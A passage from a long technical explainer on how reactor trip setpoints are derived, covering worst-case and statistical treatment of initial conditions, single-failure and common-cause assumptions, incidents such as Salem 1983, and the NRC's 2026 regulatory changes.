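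They argue against using dryout as the point of damage. Even if they are right, a second trip parameter is still valuable, because the first may fail or respond poorly to an event that nobody analysed.

### Events outside the design basis

Designers leave some events off the main list because they judge them too unlikely. The NRC calls these beyond-design-basis events, and they often involve several independent failures at once. Operating experience has led the agency to require plants to deal with a few of them anyway, including an AOO in which the reactor fails to trip and station blackout, in which both the grid and the plant's emergency generators fail. The NRC added requirements for the loss of all alternating current after a tsunami left several reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan without it in 2011.

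The NRC put these events under separate rules and left them outside the design basis. Analysts typically use realistic inputs for them, rather than the conservative inputs used for design-basis events. They therefore have little influence on trip limits, and no limit would help if the reactor failed to trip. GE Hitachi draws a similar boundary for its small reactor. Closure of one steam isolation valve is an AOO, but the same closure followed by a failure to insert the control rods is a "design extension condition". The boundary thus depends on how many things go wrong together as well as on the initiating event.

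Judgements about combinations of failures depend on the assumption that the failures are independent. Suppose two backup generators each fail to start once in a thousand attempts. If the failures are independent, both will fail about once in a million attempts. But if one flood can disable both generators, the chance of losing both is at least the chance of that flood, which may be far higher than one in a million.

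Trips give some protection against events nobody listed, because they respond to flux, temperature and pressure whatever the cause. The AP1000 designers assumed a maximum reactivity insertion rate higher than two control banks could produce together at full speed, so their results also cover other faults that add reactivity in a similar way. Gottula places slow boron dilution at the low end of the same range of rates. The protection is weaker when an event changes how power is distributed within the core, as the withdrawal of a single rod assembly does, because measurements of the whole plant may then poorly indicate conditions at the hottest spot.

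The NRC's July 2026 proposal would define both "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" to focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the agency promises guidance with "data-backed thresholds". Applicants could also propose a reactivity accident specific to their design instead of analysing control rod ejection or drop. The NRC's chairman said in July that the Commission aimed to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

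Numerical frequency thresholds could make sorting more consistent for events with a long operating record, such as turbine trips. For an event that has never happened, an applicant would have to estimate the frequency from a plant model, which may omit the same failures as the event list.

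## Worst-case starting conditions and their statistical alternatives

An upset can begin at any moment of normal operation, so the reactor's exact initial state can't be known in advance, but the calculation must start from definite values of power, temperature and pressure. Traditionally, analysts use bounding initial conditions, the most unfavourable values that operation and measurement error allow. A typical Westinghouse set for DNB analyses combines power 2 per cent above nominal, coolant temperature 6.5°F (3.6°C) above nominal, and pressure 30 pounds per square inch below nominal.

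Each of these offsets lowers the calculated DNBR. Higher power raises the heat flux and lowers the critical heat flux. Hotter inlet water lowers the critical heat flux further because it needs less heat to boil. Lower pressure lowers the boiling point, by about 2°F for a 30 psi drop at the usual operating pressure. Together, the temperature and pressure offsets put the coolant about 8.5°F closer to boiling at the start of the analysis. The core limits behind Westinghouse's temperature trips also assume reduced coolant flow.

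The 2 per cent comes from the way plants measure their power. Operators calibrate the neutron instruments against a heat balance, in which they multiply the flow of feedwater by the heat each kilogram gains in the steam generators. If the flow meter reads 2 per cent low, a reactor at an indicated 100 per cent is at about 102 per cent. The other two offsets cover errors in the gauges and the small drift the control systems allow around their targets.

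This method is attractive because the analyst needs to know only the ends of the ranges, not how often the power reads low or whether low readings tend to occur when the water is hot. The NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005) accordingly accepts bounding values for starting conditions and setpoints. The uncertainty in the calculation must still be smaller than the design margin.

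### The unfavourable direction can change

Low pressure is the worse starting point for DNB, but a high start may be worse for peak coolant pressure because it leaves less room below the limit. A low start could still lead to a higher peak by delaying the trip. Suppose normal pressure is 2,250 pounds per square inch and the high-pressure trip acts at 2,400. The pressure has to rise by 120 to reach the trip from a start at 2,280, and by 180 from a start at 2,220. The reactor keeps producing heat for longer from the lower start, and the peak could be higher, so an analyst may have to run both cases.

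The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safety guide *SSG-2* (Dusic, D'Auria and colleagues, 2010) explains that one set of conservative starting values may not give conservative results for every criterion, so analysts should choose the set separately for each transient and each criterion. They should also check how the starting values interact with the setpoints of the safety and control systems.

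Dusic and colleagues add that pessimistic assumptions can produce the wrong sequence of events and so hide a safety problem. At Robinson, for example, assuming that the relief valves and spray fail would probably have hidden the longer loss-of-load sequence, which brought the fuel close to its DNBR limit.

### Conditions that no instrument shows

Gauges measure power, temperature and pressure, but the margin to DNB also depends on how power is distributed along the core. That distribution depends partly on xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons very strongly. Most xenon-135 forms when radioactive iodine decays, several hours after the fission that produced the iodine. The xenon pattern therefore lags behind when operators move the control rods or change power, and power can swing between the top and bottom of the core for a day or more. As a result, two reactors with the same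 power and temperature can have quite different hot spots.

Reactivity feedback, the effect of temperature on the chain reaction, also changes over a fuel cycle. Early in the cycle the water contains a lot of boron, and warming it does little to restrain the power, so upsets that heat the water are worse then. Late in the cycle, when most of the boron is gone, the feedback is strong. Upsets that cool the water are then worse, because the feedback pushes power up. Operators know the date in the cycle, but the analysis has to hold on every date.

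Analysts choose these inputs by searching for the worst case. Siemens Power Corporation's *Statistical Setpoint/Transient Methodology For Westinghouse Type Reactors* (1994) describes one such search. Siemens engineers use a three-dimensional model to simulate the fuel's burnup through its earlier cycles and the cycle under study. They impose severe xenon distributions at various power levels, control rod positions and stages of burnup, and calculate the resulting power shapes. Many of these shapes have about the same imbalance between the top and bottom halves of the core, which is all that the detectors outside the core can measure. For each small range of imbalance, the engineers keep the shape that reaches fuel melting at the lowest power. They make a separate selection for DNB.

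The Westinghouse trip report that Rahe (1986) submitted to the NRC describes a similar procedure. Analysts calculate the highest local power peaks for expected and unexpected manoeuvres and draw an envelope over them. Both searches can find the worst state only among those that analysts thought to generate, so they have the same weakness as the list of initiating events.

### Stacking errors and combining them

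Three measurements are unlikely to all be wrong by their full uncertainty in the unfavorable direction at the same time. An example with invented sensitivities shows how much this matters. Suppose a transient that starts from nominal conditions has a minimum DNBR of 1.27, and the limit is 1.17.

| Error in the starting condition | Reduction in minimum DNBR |
|---|---|
| Temperature 6.5°F high | 0.06 |
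| Power 2 per cent high | 0.03 |
| Pressure 30 pounds per square inch low | 0.02 |

Stacking the errors means adding them:

0.06 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.11

The minimum DNBR is then 1.16 and the transient fails. If the errors are independent, their variances add instead, so the analyst takes the square root of the sum of the squares:

√(0.06² + 0.03² + 0.02²) = 0.07

The minimum is now 1.20 and the transient passes, although the reactor is unchanged. If the errors are normally distributed and each figure in the table covers 95 per cent of cases, the combined allowance of 0.07 also covers 95 per cent. The stacked allowance of 0.11 covers about 99.5 per cent, which is stricter than the 95/95 criterion requires.

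The reduction in the allowance depends on the errors being independent. If one faulty signal could make both the temperature and the power wrong, the analyst should add those two errors before combining their sum with the pressure error. The allowance then becomes √(0.09² + 0.02²), or about 0.092, and the transient only just passes. A Westinghouse setpoint report filed with the NRC follows this rule, adding errors that depend on each other arithmetically within a group and combining only the independent groups statistically.

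The analyst can also include the error of the DNB correlation. For XNB, the limit of 1.17 is about 0.18 above the correlation's mean of 0.985. Combining 0.18 with the 0.07 for starting conditions gives about 0.19, which puts the limit at 1.18. The transient may then start from nominal values, and its minimum of 1.27 is 0.09 above the new limit. The margin was 0.03 when the analyst combined only the starting conditions, and negative when the analyst stacked them. Real methods include many more uncertainties.

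### Four ways to mix caution and realism

SSG-2 sorts safety analyses by how much pessimism they retain. The IAEA published a revised edition, Rev. 1, in 2019. The options in the 2010 edition, as Dusic and colleagues describe them, are:

| Option | Computer model | Starting conditions | Equipment assumed to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conservative | Conservative | Conservative |
| 2 | Best estimate | Conservative | Conservative |
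| 3 | Best estimate, with uncertainties | Realistic, with uncertainties | Conservative |
| 4 | Best estimate | Realistic | From a probabilistic analysis |

A best-estimate model aims to predict what would really happen, without deliberate bias towards bad results. In Option 3, called "best estimate plus uncertainty", analysts combine the uncertainties in the plant conditions and the model, and commonly have to show at least a 95 per cent probability that the result meets the criterion. In 2010 many countries were using Option 2, while Option 4 was not yet widely used.

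Option 3 retains some of the older practice's conservatism. In a loss-of-coolant analysis, for example, the analyst may still have to assume the most unfavourable power that normal operation allows and the worst time in the fuel cycle. The analyst then treats the remaining uncertainty around that state statistically, but still treats equipment conservatively.

### Westinghouse's thermal design procedures

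Westinghouse has moved starting-condition uncertainties into the DNBR limit in a series of methods, beginning with the Improved Thermal Design Procedure and the Revised Thermal Design Procedure. *Westinghouse Thermal Design Procedure (WTDP)* (Sung and Singh, 2020) presents a newer version with which the company intends to replace both.

According to the NRC evaluation, the newer procedure builds up the limit by repeated random sampling, known as the Monte Carlo method:

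1. The analyst picks a random operating state: a power and power distribution, a coolant temperature, a flow and a pressure.
2. A computer program calculates the minimum DNBR twice, once with every input at its expected value and once with random errors in the measurements, the fuel's dimensions and the flow into the assemblies. The difference between the two results is called ΔDNBR.
3. The analyst draws a random DNBR from the statistics of the DNB correlation, and increases it to allow for error in the computer program.
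4. The sum of this DNBR and ΔDNBR is one sample. The analyst repeats the process for many states and takes the 95/95 upper limit of all the samples.

If the samples are normally distributed, the last step uses the same formula as the XNB limit, mean + k × standard deviation. If they are not, the analyst ranks them and uses one of the highest. The simplest version of this method needs only 59 samples and takes the highest as the 95/95 limit, because the chance that all 59 fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent.

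Plants do not have to sample every input. Westinghouse uses a conservative value for any uncertainty left out of the sampling, which the NRC staff expected to be more cautious than sampling it.

The staff questioned why the procedure treats all operating states as equally likely when a real reactor spends far more time in some than in others. Westinghouse replied that this gives a higher limit than a bell curve would. The staff agreed that it often does, because it puts more weight on the extremes, which are usually the worst cases. But they noted that equal weighting "is not inherently conservative". It would not help if the worst state lay in the middle of the range, as the worst rod withdrawal speed did at Robinson. The staff still found the distributions reasonable.

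The staff also asked what happens when the program crashes on one of the random states. An analyst who could discard such cases freely might lose the worst ones. Westinghouse supplied criteria that exclude physically impossible combinations, and the staff accepted them partly because they don't allow a case to be excluded for an unfavourable result.

### Siemens' statistical setpoints

Westinghouse's procedure produces a DNBR limit, whereas the Siemens Power Corporation method extends to the two trips based on the coolant's temperature rise, ΔT.

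The engineers begin with nominal inputs and find the ΔT at which the DNBR would just reach its limit for a range of coolant temperatures and pressures. Next they vary the uncertain inputs and fit a simple polynomial, called a response surface, to the results. They use the polynomial in place of the full program, which would take too long to run thousands of times. They then apply Monte Carlo sampling to the surface to find how far the permissible ΔT could fall, including the effects of errors in the temperature and pressure readings and in the fit itself.

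The engineers subtract the 95/95 allowance from the nominal values and choose a trip function that stays within the reduced values. They similarly analyze individual transients, such as an uncontrolled rod withdrawal, and keep the more restrictive trip value.

The NRC accepted the method in December 1993 on the advice of a reviewer at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The main difficulty was that a response surface describes the uncertainty around one chosen operating point, and the uncertainty may be larger elsewhere. Siemens showed that its rule for choosing the point found the largest uncertainty for the DNB lines. The reviewer accepted this only for the variables and error sizes that Siemens assumed, and asked for a new check if either changed.

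The rule did not give the largest uncertainty for transients in which flow falls or pressure rises. For those, Siemens must use the operating conditions that give the most conservative trip value, so the statistical method still includes a bounding choice. Two further conditions concerned a newer DNB correlation, which still needed approval at the time of the review, and plants with more of their steam generator tubes plugged.

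### Power uprates from better flow meters

Reducing the 2 per cent power allowance is worth money because it lets a plant produce more power. For many years, Appendix K to 10 CFR Part 50 required the full allowance in loss-of-coolant analyses. In 2000 the NRC changed the rule to let licensees use a smaller figure if they could justify it. Many plants have since installed ultrasonic meters, which measure feedwater flow more accurately, and have applied to raise their licensed power. The NRC calls these increases measurement uncertainty recapture uprates, and each is below 2 per cent.

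For example, the analyses for a reactor with a licensed thermal power of 3,000 megawatts might start at 102 per cent of that power, or 3,060 megawatts, to allow for measurement uncertainty. If a new meter reduces the uncertainty to 0.5 per cent, the licensed power can rise by 1.5 per cent to 3,045 megawatts, since 3,045 × 1.005 is about 3,060. Any analysis that started at 3,060 megawatts still starts there.

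The trips need more attention because their settings are percentages of licensed power. An analytical limit of 118 per cent used to be 3,540 megawatts and would now be 3,593. Either the owner would have to lower the limit to about 116.3 per cent to keep the old value in megawatts, or the analyst would have to show that the higher power is acceptable.

The new margin also depends on the meter's accuracy. If the error were still 2 per cent, the reactor could be running at 3,106 megawatts, a power the analysis does not cover.

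### The dispute over CANDU overpower trips

In Canada, the choice between worst-case and statistical methods led to a long debate about the neutron overpower trip, which protects CANDU reactors during a slow loss of regulation. The trip has to act before the fuel in any channel dries out. As a plant ages, its cooling system works less well and dryout begins at a lower power. The required setpoint also falls, until the operator has to reduce power to avoid unnecessary trips. Laratta (2013), in *Variable ROP Setpoints Remove Random Epistemic Detector Error*, describes the debate as being about raising setpoints to delay these power reductions.

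The best setpoint varies from day to day. If power could rise by 20 per cent before the first channel dries out, and the flux detectors now read 95 per cent, they would read 95 × 1.20 = 114 per cent at dryout, which is the ideal setpoint for that day. After some refuelling, the margin might be 15 per cent and the reading 98 per cent, which gives an ideal setpoint of about 113 per cent. The plant must use a single setpoint, chosen without knowing what state the reactor will be in when a fault occurs.

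Ontario's nuclear plants used the SIMBRASS program for over 20 years to calculate trip setpoints. Levine, Blake and Attia, in *SIMBRASS and Neutron Overpower Analysis*, explain that it samples the uncertainties at random and finds the setpoint that gives a 98 per cent probability of a trip before dryout. It repeats this for a large number of flux shapes, the patterns of power across the core, including some caused by xenon or faulty control. The plant then uses the lowest setpoint, so the method is statistical within each flux shape but takes the worst case among them.

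Ontario Power Generation and Bruce Power, which operate the plants, proposed a different method using extreme value statistics (EVS). Holliday, Phan and Nainer write in *Compliance Strategy for Statistically Based Neutron Overpower Protection Safety Analysis Methodology* that the method treats natural variation separately from lack of knowledge and weights the initial core states by their probability. It is meant to produce a setpoint that, with 95 per cent confidence, trips the reactor in time in at least 95 per cent of events.

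The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) asked the statistician Anthony O'Hagan to check the EVS method. O'Hagan (2013), in *OPG/BP 2010 EVS Methodology for Calculation of NOP Trip Setpoint*, found the theory correct and tested the method on simulated problems with known answers. A good method should give an unsafe setpoint in no more than 5 per cent of trials. In the most realistic simulation, EVS stayed well below that limit when its inputs were sound, and often gave no unsafe setpoints. On a simpler problem, variants of the traditional approach never gave an unsafe setpoint, but their setpoints were much further from the correct value. This supports the companies' view that the old method needlessly reduces operating margin.

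On the simpler problem, one test with correct inputs and 100 sampled core states still gave unsafe answers in 14.2 per cent of trials. In another test the figure was close to 100 per cent, because the analysts had assumed larger errors in the physics programs than there really were. Overstating the error, normally a cautious choice, may have done harm here because the method removes the program's error from the observed variation between core states, and removing too much makes the reactor look steadier than it is. O'Hagan concluded that each application would need its own evidence that the method was safe.

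Three years later, O'Hagan (2016), in *Application of Bayes Method in Evaluation of ROP/NOP Trip Setpoint*, found that the traditional method used some statistically unsound probability distributions and mixed natural variation with uncertainty from lack of knowledge. A single round of sampling might show that the trip works in 98 per cent of events without measuring the uncertainty in that figure. O'Hagan proposed two nested rounds. The outer round draws a possible version of the unknown distributions, and the inner round simulates many events under that version. Together they give the probability that the success rate reaches the target.

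Laratta argues that the supporters of EVS never ruled out excessive caution elsewhere in the setpoint design as the real problem, and that the defenders of the traditional method never restated its basis. Laratta would replace the fixed setpoint with one that changes continuously with the detector readings, which would remove the need for an allowance for errors in simulated readings. The change would require new trip circuits as well as new calculations.

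The two sides also disagree about what the 95 per cent refers to, which better statistics would not settle. Suppose there are 20 equally likely flux shapes, and a setpoint always works for 19 of them and never for the last. It succeeds in 95 per cent of events on average, but a reactor with the last shape has no protection from this trip. Using the lowest setpoint calculated for any of the shapes prevents this, but the reactor must then run every day as if the worst shape were present. O'Hagan's proposed framework calculates the success rate for each shape and the weighted average of those rates, but it does not determine which of them a plant must satisfy.

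## Single failures and the equipment an analysis may rely on

After fixing the state in which an upset begins, the analyst must decide which equipment to assume works. A trip limit that protects the fuel when every sensor, valve and pump works may not protect it when one of them is broken. American practice is to assume one additional failure, the most harmful one, and to rely only on equipment that meets safety standards.

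### What counts as a single failure

The NRC's review plan defines a single failure as an occurrence that leaves a component unable to perform its safety function. Any failures that result from the same occurrence count as part of the same single failure. If a short circuit in one power supply disables two pressure sensors, that is one single failure, and the analyst has to assume both sensors are lost. The single-failure criterion requires protection and safety systems to perform their safety functions despite the most limiting failure of this kind.

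The analyst must consider the failure of any electrical or instrument component at any time during the event. For fluid systems, the plan distinguishes active from passive failures. In an active failure, a part does not move when it should, as when a pump does not start or a valve sticks, or moves when it should not. A passive failure is a leak or a mechanical fault that disturbs the flow path. Analysts consider passive failures as initiating events and during long-term cooling, so an analysis that starts with a pipe break need not add a second break a minute later. In SECY-77-439, a 1977 paper to the Commission on the single-failure criterion, NRC staff judged most passive failures in fluid systems too improbable to add to the initiating event.

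The analysis assumes a single failure in addition to the initiating event, and usually a stuck control rod as well. For example, the initiating event might be a coolant pump stopping, and the single failure might be a flow measurement channel that fails to signal the loss of flow. When the control rods drop, the analyst also assumes that the assembly that absorbs the most neutrons sticks above the core. This stuck rod does not count as the single failure, because General Design Criterion 26 separately requires a margin for malfunctions such as stuck rods. The stuck rod weakens the shutdown, while the single failure may delay it or remove some of the cooling that follows.

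### One failed channel in a two-out-of-four trip

Many reactors measure each trip variable with four channels, each with its own sensor and electronics, and trip when any two pass the setpoint. A single channel therefore cannot shut the plant down with a false signal or prevent a trip by failing to respond. According to the NRC's *Technical Specifications for Anticipatory Trips*, an evaluation first made in 1984, such designs are intended so that a failed channel may cause an unnecessary trip but never stops another channel from tripping the reactor.

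In a hypothetical upset, power rises faster on one side of the core than on the other. Channel A reaches the setpoint at 10.0 seconds, B at 10.2, C at 10.5 and D at 11.0.

| State of the channels | Time of trip signal |
|---|---|
| All four work | 10.2 s |
| C or D is silent | 10.2 s |
| A or B is silent | 10.5 s |
| D is stuck in the tripped state | 10.0 s |
| A is out for maintenance and B is silent | 11.0 s |

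A failed channel can delay the second signal and let the upset go further before it arrives, though the setpoint and the analytical limit stay the same. The analyst therefore has to use 10.5 seconds here, or 11.0 if the plant may run with a channel out of service. In an upset that affects the whole core evenly, all four channels reach the setpoint at about the same time, so losing one makes almost no difference.

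The single failure often matters more after the trip. A plant that loses its feedwater depends on emergency pumps to remove the decay heat, and if it has two, losing one could halve the cooling. An analyst therefore has to try the failure in different places for each acceptance criterion.

### Equipment the analysis may credit

An analysis credits a piece of equipment when it relies on that equipment to meet an acceptance criterion. NRC reviewers check that the applicant has credited only safety-related equipment, which must meet the strictest quality requirements, and has allowed for single failures in it. Crediting equipment also restricts operation, because the technical specifications must then include conditions for keeping it available. For new reactors with passive safety systems, the analysis must show that the plant can reach and keep a safe state for 72 hours without operator action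 or ordinary power supplies.

Ordinary control systems can make the analysed result worse but can seldom improve it. If one is running when the upset begins, the analyst assumes that it keeps running and may not assume a breakdown that would end the event. The NRC's example is the feedwater control system, which is assumed to keep working normally while control rods accidentally withdraw. In Gottula's loss-of-load analysis, the working relief valves and spray also make the result worse. The analyst also cannot rely on standby equipment as a main line of defence.

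Reviewers allow some exceptions. In the analysis of a main steam line break, the single failure may disable a safety-related valve, and a 1976 NRC staff document discusses crediting ordinary valves in the steam and feedwater lines as a backup. The applicant must justify this, and the ordinary equipment cannot be the primary means of meeting the criterion.

### Anticipatory trips

Some trips act at the start of an upset, before the reactor has changed much. The most familiar one shuts down the reactor when the turbine trips. Low oil pressure in the turbine's controls or closed stop valves trigger it, and it works only above a preset power, such as 10 per cent. The NRC calls these anticipatory trips and defines them as trips that the safety analysis does not credit, even to satisfy the single-failure criterion.

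So the analysis ignores a trip that would probably act first. During startup, one neutron trip typically acts at about 0.01 per cent of full power, but the licensing calculation assumes that power rises until it reaches the trip at around 25 per cent. Ignoring the earlier trip is conservative, and it means the owner does not have to qualify that trip's equipment, which may be difficult. The turbine's sensors, for example, are usually in a building that was not designed to withstand the plant's worst earthquake.

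There was a price for leaving these trips out. Regulators originally regarded them as a convenience for the owner and set no technical specifications for them, and NRC inspectors later found that some older plants did little or no maintenance on them. The agency estimated what neglecting the turbine signal could do at Westinghouse and Combustion Engineering plants:

2.12 × (0.01 − 0.0001) × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.00001 per reactor-year

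There are 2.12 turbine trips and similar events a year. Neglect raises the chance that the signal fails from 0.0001 to 0.01. When the signal fails, a relief valve on the primary system opens half the time. The valve sticks open once in a hundred openings, and the operators fail to isolate it one time in ten. Neglect therefore adds about one small loss-of-coolant accident in 100,000 reactor-years. The 0.01 was a judgement informed by conversations with the inspector who raised the issue, so this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of several. It still shows that an uncredited trip can reduce real risk.

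If an analyst credits an anticipatory trip, the trip is no longer anticipatory by the NRC's definition. It must meet the same standards as any other credited trip, including the single-failure criterion, and it needs a setting in the technical specifications that the owner must test and maintain.

Crediting the turbine signal can also change the analytical limit of a different trip. In Gottula's loss-of-load calculation, the overtemperature trip started the rods falling at 15.5 seconds. A credited turbine signal would have dropped them within a second or two, and the overtemperature trip would no longer have had to protect the fuel in that event. If loss of load had been the only event near the DNBR limit, the owner could have argued for a less restrictive overtemperature limit. At Robinson the gain would have been small, because the rod withdrawal also brought the DNBR down to 1.19, and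 a turbine signal gives no protection in that event. The reverse case is more worrying, because an owner who finds a credited signal unreliable and has to give it up must cover the event with another trip, which may need a tighter limit.

### Failures with a shared cause

The single-failure criterion leads designers to install spare channels, pumps and valves. According to *Application of the Single Failure Criterion to the Advanced CANDU Reactor (ACR)* (Nie, Stretch and colleagues, 2006), this works well against random failures, which the criterion is meant to address. It works much less well when one cause disables all the spares, such as a flood that might disable both backup generators.

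Suppose each of the four channels stays silent once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least three are silent together, so that no trip occurs, is

4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004

or about 4 in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a shared cause, such as a calibration mistake that a technician repeats on all four. The chance of no trip is then at least 1 in 1,000, some 250 times higher. A fifth channel of the same type, calibrated by the same technician, would hardly help. The design passes the single-failure criterion in both cases.

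In practice, analysts apply the criterion to one component and any other failures it causes. They do not assume that all the identical parts of a system fail together, although one could argue that the definition already covers a calibration mistake, which is strictly one occurrence with several consequences. The NRC's study of anticipatory trips illustrates the difference between these two kinds of failure. It assumed that if poor maintenance disabled one channel of a trip, the other channel was quite likely to be out as well. But to estimate how much better maintenance would improve the whole trip system, it multiplied the failure rates of four different trips as though they were independent and got an improvement of about 10⁻¹⁴ per demand. Failures common to the whole system cancelled out of that comparison because the study assumed that better maintenance of one trip would not affect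 them, but they would dominate any estimate of the probability that the rods fail to drop.

### Salem, 1983

Salem Unit 1, a Westinghouse reactor in New Jersey, was starting up on February 25, 1983, when the water level in a steam generator fell too low. The protection system correctly sent a trip signal. Two circuit breakers in series carried the current that held up the control rods, and opening either one would have dropped the rods, but neither opened. An operator tripped the reactor by hand about 30 seconds later, and because power was low, the fuel was not damaged.

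The design met the single-failure criterion, since either breaker could have failed without preventing the trip. But both breakers used the same type of device to open automatically, and both devices stuck after poor maintenance. The manual trip succeeded because it also energised a second coil in each breaker, which the automatic signal did not use. The breakers had also failed to open automatically three days earlier, but nobody had noticed because an operator had tripped the reactor by hand at almost the same moment.

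Trips on several different variables would not have helped at Salem, because the signals from neutron flux, temperature, pressure and water level all went to the same two breakers. No choice of analytical limit would have helped either, because the rods did not drop even though the signal was on time.

### Anticipated transients without scram

An AOO in which the reactor trip fails is called an anticipated transient without scram (ATWS). In an early draft on ATWS, NRC staff said it should be a design-basis accident, with its own safety objective to keep it to a small part of the overall risk. That would have required conservative assumptions and safety-related equipment.

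The Commission chose a narrower remedy in 1984, when it issued 10 CFR 50.62. Every pressurised water reactor must have equipment that automatically starts the auxiliary feedwater and trips the turbine, and this equipment must be independent of the reactor trip system and different in kind from it. If the rods do not fall after a loss of feedwater, the steam generators boil dry and the primary water heats up, which raises the pressure sharply. Tripping the turbine conserves the water left in the steam generators, auxiliary feedwater replaces some of what is lost, and the hotter primary water gradually slows the chain reaction. Plants built by Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox must also have a second, different system for dropping the rods, but Westinghouse plants need not. Boiling water reactors have separate requirements, including an alternative way to insert the rods.

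The rule therefore requires equipment but does not change the trip limits. The NRC reconsidered the classification while drafting its July 2026 proposal and at first placed such events within the design basis. It then decided that experience with ATWS and station blackout had shown that plants could deal with such events adequately without that classification.

### Functional diversity in the UK EPR

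The British version of the EPR had to meet a broader test, functional diversity, which assumes the loss of all the identical parts rather than only one, as the single-failure criterion does. AREVA and EDF's *Adequacy of the UK EPR design regarding functional diversity* (2012) covers every fault expected more than once in 1,000 reactor-years. For each fault, it assumes the loss of each whole safety function in turn, such as the rapid insertion of the rods, and shows that a different means can do the same job.

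For example, after a small break in the primary system, the protection system would normally trip the reactor on low pressure in the pressuriser. If the computer platform behind the protection system fails, a separate automation system trips the reactor on low pressure in the pipe that carries hot water from the core. If the trip signal arrives but the rods jam, another system injects concentrated boron. The analysts picked this event because nobody can isolate the break and because about 100 kilograms of water escape every second at the start, compared with about 25 for a ruptured steam generator tube. Its estimated frequency is about 6 in 10,000 reactor-years, just below the cut-off, but they included it to check that the results did not suddenly get much worse there.

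AREVA and EDF keep conservative values for starting conditions and setpoints, whereas American ATWS analysis typically uses realistic inputs. To offset this conservatism, the results only have to meet the looser criteria for rarer faults. The backup trip also needs an analytical limit, which an analyst can derive the same way as the primary trip's limit, but with the primary trip removed from the analysis. Canada's second trip parameter for CANDU reactors has a similar role.

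The method is limited because the signal that starts the boron injection comes from the same computer platform as the normal trip. The boron injection protects against jammed rods, and the second trip signal protects against a failed platform, but neither automatically protects against both at once.

### Whether to replace the criterion

In 2003 the Commission told its staff to look for alternatives to the single-failure criterion based on risk. The staff reported in the NRC's *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Alternatives to the Single-Failure Criterion* (SECY-05-0138, 2005). The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the Commission, reviewed the draft in *Draft Commission Paper on “Risk-Informed Alternatives to the Single Failure Criterion”* (2005).

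The best evidence for a change came from risk models in which the staff varied the redundancy of different systems and calculated how often the core would be damaged. The effect differed by a factor of about 100 between systems. Removing spares greatly increased the frequency of core damage in some cases and made virtually no difference in others. A rule that requires protection against one failure everywhere will therefore add very little safety in some places and too little in others. The committee listed several kinds of failure that redundancy alone may not cover, including common causes, failed support systems, equipment that shares a room, and repeated human error. The NRC had already needed extra rules for station blackout, ATWS and auxiliary feedwater.

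The staff considered carrying on case by case, or one of three larger changes:

- Use accident frequencies to decide which failures an analysis must assume. Very unlikely combinations would drop out, and likely ones could come in.
- Relax the redundancy requirements for systems that matter little to safety.
- Set a reliability target for each safety function, with more redundancy and diversity for frequent events than for rare ones.

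The first of these would affect trip limits most directly, because it would change the failures assumed in the Chapter 15 analyses. The third deals best with common-cause failures, because a designer cannot meet a demanding reliability target by adding copies of a part that all fail together. But the committee pointed out that it would be hard to enforce, because someone has to decide when a plant has missed its target. A pump that is expected to fail once in 1,000 demands may still meet its target even if it fails on the second demand.

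However, the committee found that the search for the worst single failure makes designers study their systems for weaknesses and has generally led to robust designs. The criterion also needs no failure rates. This is an advantage for a new type of reactor, because the rates would have to come from other equipment or from judgement, and common-cause rates are the hardest to estimate. Inspectors can also check that a second valve exists far more easily than they can check that a probability is right.

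The staff recommended none of the alternatives, and the committee agreed that it was too early to choose one. The Commission then made the work part of a wider plan, and in 2006 the NRC asked for comments on new licensing rules, Part 53, that would not depend on the type of reactor.

### What the 2026 rule changes did

Part 53 came another twenty years later, when the NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026) took effect on April 29, 2026, as an alternative to the older rules. Applicants who use it must carry out a probabilistic risk assessment, another systematic risk evaluation, or a combination of the two. The law firm Perkins Coie and the American Action Forum, a policy institute, both describe this as a departure from bounding analyses and single-failure assumptions.

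Part 53 still calls for redundancy. In CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, the definition of defence in depth calls for at least two independent and redundant layers, so that the plant never relies exclusively on one. The redundancy applies to layers of defence, such as a barrier or a shutdown function, and a designer could provide it with fewer spare components inside each layer.

Plants licensed under Parts 50 and 52, which include the whole existing American fleet, keep the single-failure criterion. It is part of the General Design Criteria, and the July 2026 proposal would make it easier to depart from those criteria. Applicants could also propose risk-informed alternatives to fixed acceptance criteria. Licensees could use risk results to show that a plant change does not need prior approval, although according to Power Magazine the NRC says that this would not "replace or supplant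 the deterministic licensing basis". The proposal would not change the existing requirements for ATWS and station blackout.

Dropping the single-failure assumption would probably have little effect on trip limits. In the four-channel example, it would bring the trip signal forward from 10.5 seconds to 10.2, and in an upset that affects all channels equally it would change nothing. The larger savings would come from no longer having to duplicate pumps, valves and generators.

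## Finding the value at which the trip must occur

Once the analyst has settled the criterion, the events, the starting conditions and the failed equipment, only the trip value remains. The analyst finds it by trial:

1. Propose a trip value for each measured variable.
2. Simulate every relevant event, sending the trip signal when the true value of the variable reaches the proposed one.
3. Add the delay before the rods take effect, and continue until the worst moment has passed.
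4. Compare the worst result from all the events with its acceptance criterion.
5. If it fails, propose an earlier trip, shorten the delay or restrict normal operation, and run the events again.

The simulation has to continue after the trip partly because the trip itself disturbs the plant. In the *AP1000 Design Control Document*, the turbine shuts off 5 seconds after the reactor reaches a trip condition. Where this could upset the grid, the analysts assume that outside power fails 3 seconds later and the coolant pumps begin to slow down. The pumps therefore keep power for about 8 seconds after the trip condition, long enough for the rods to fall.

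An analyst can also run one event at many trip values. The *Licensee Event Report* (1978) from Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania mentions a calculation of peak coolant pressure after a feedwater pipe break as a function of the high-pressure trip setpoint. The curve shows how far the setpoint could rise before the peak pressure exceeded its limit.

Analysts do not always need the whole curve, because they can stop if the first proposed value passes. The analytical limit is therefore often a proposed value that the analysis showed to be acceptable. It may be lower than the highest safe value, and analysts may not know by how much.

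### Subtracting the overshoot

For a single variable that rises during an upset, the test in step 4 comes down to a subtraction:

analytical limit ≤ criterion − largest overshoot after the trip

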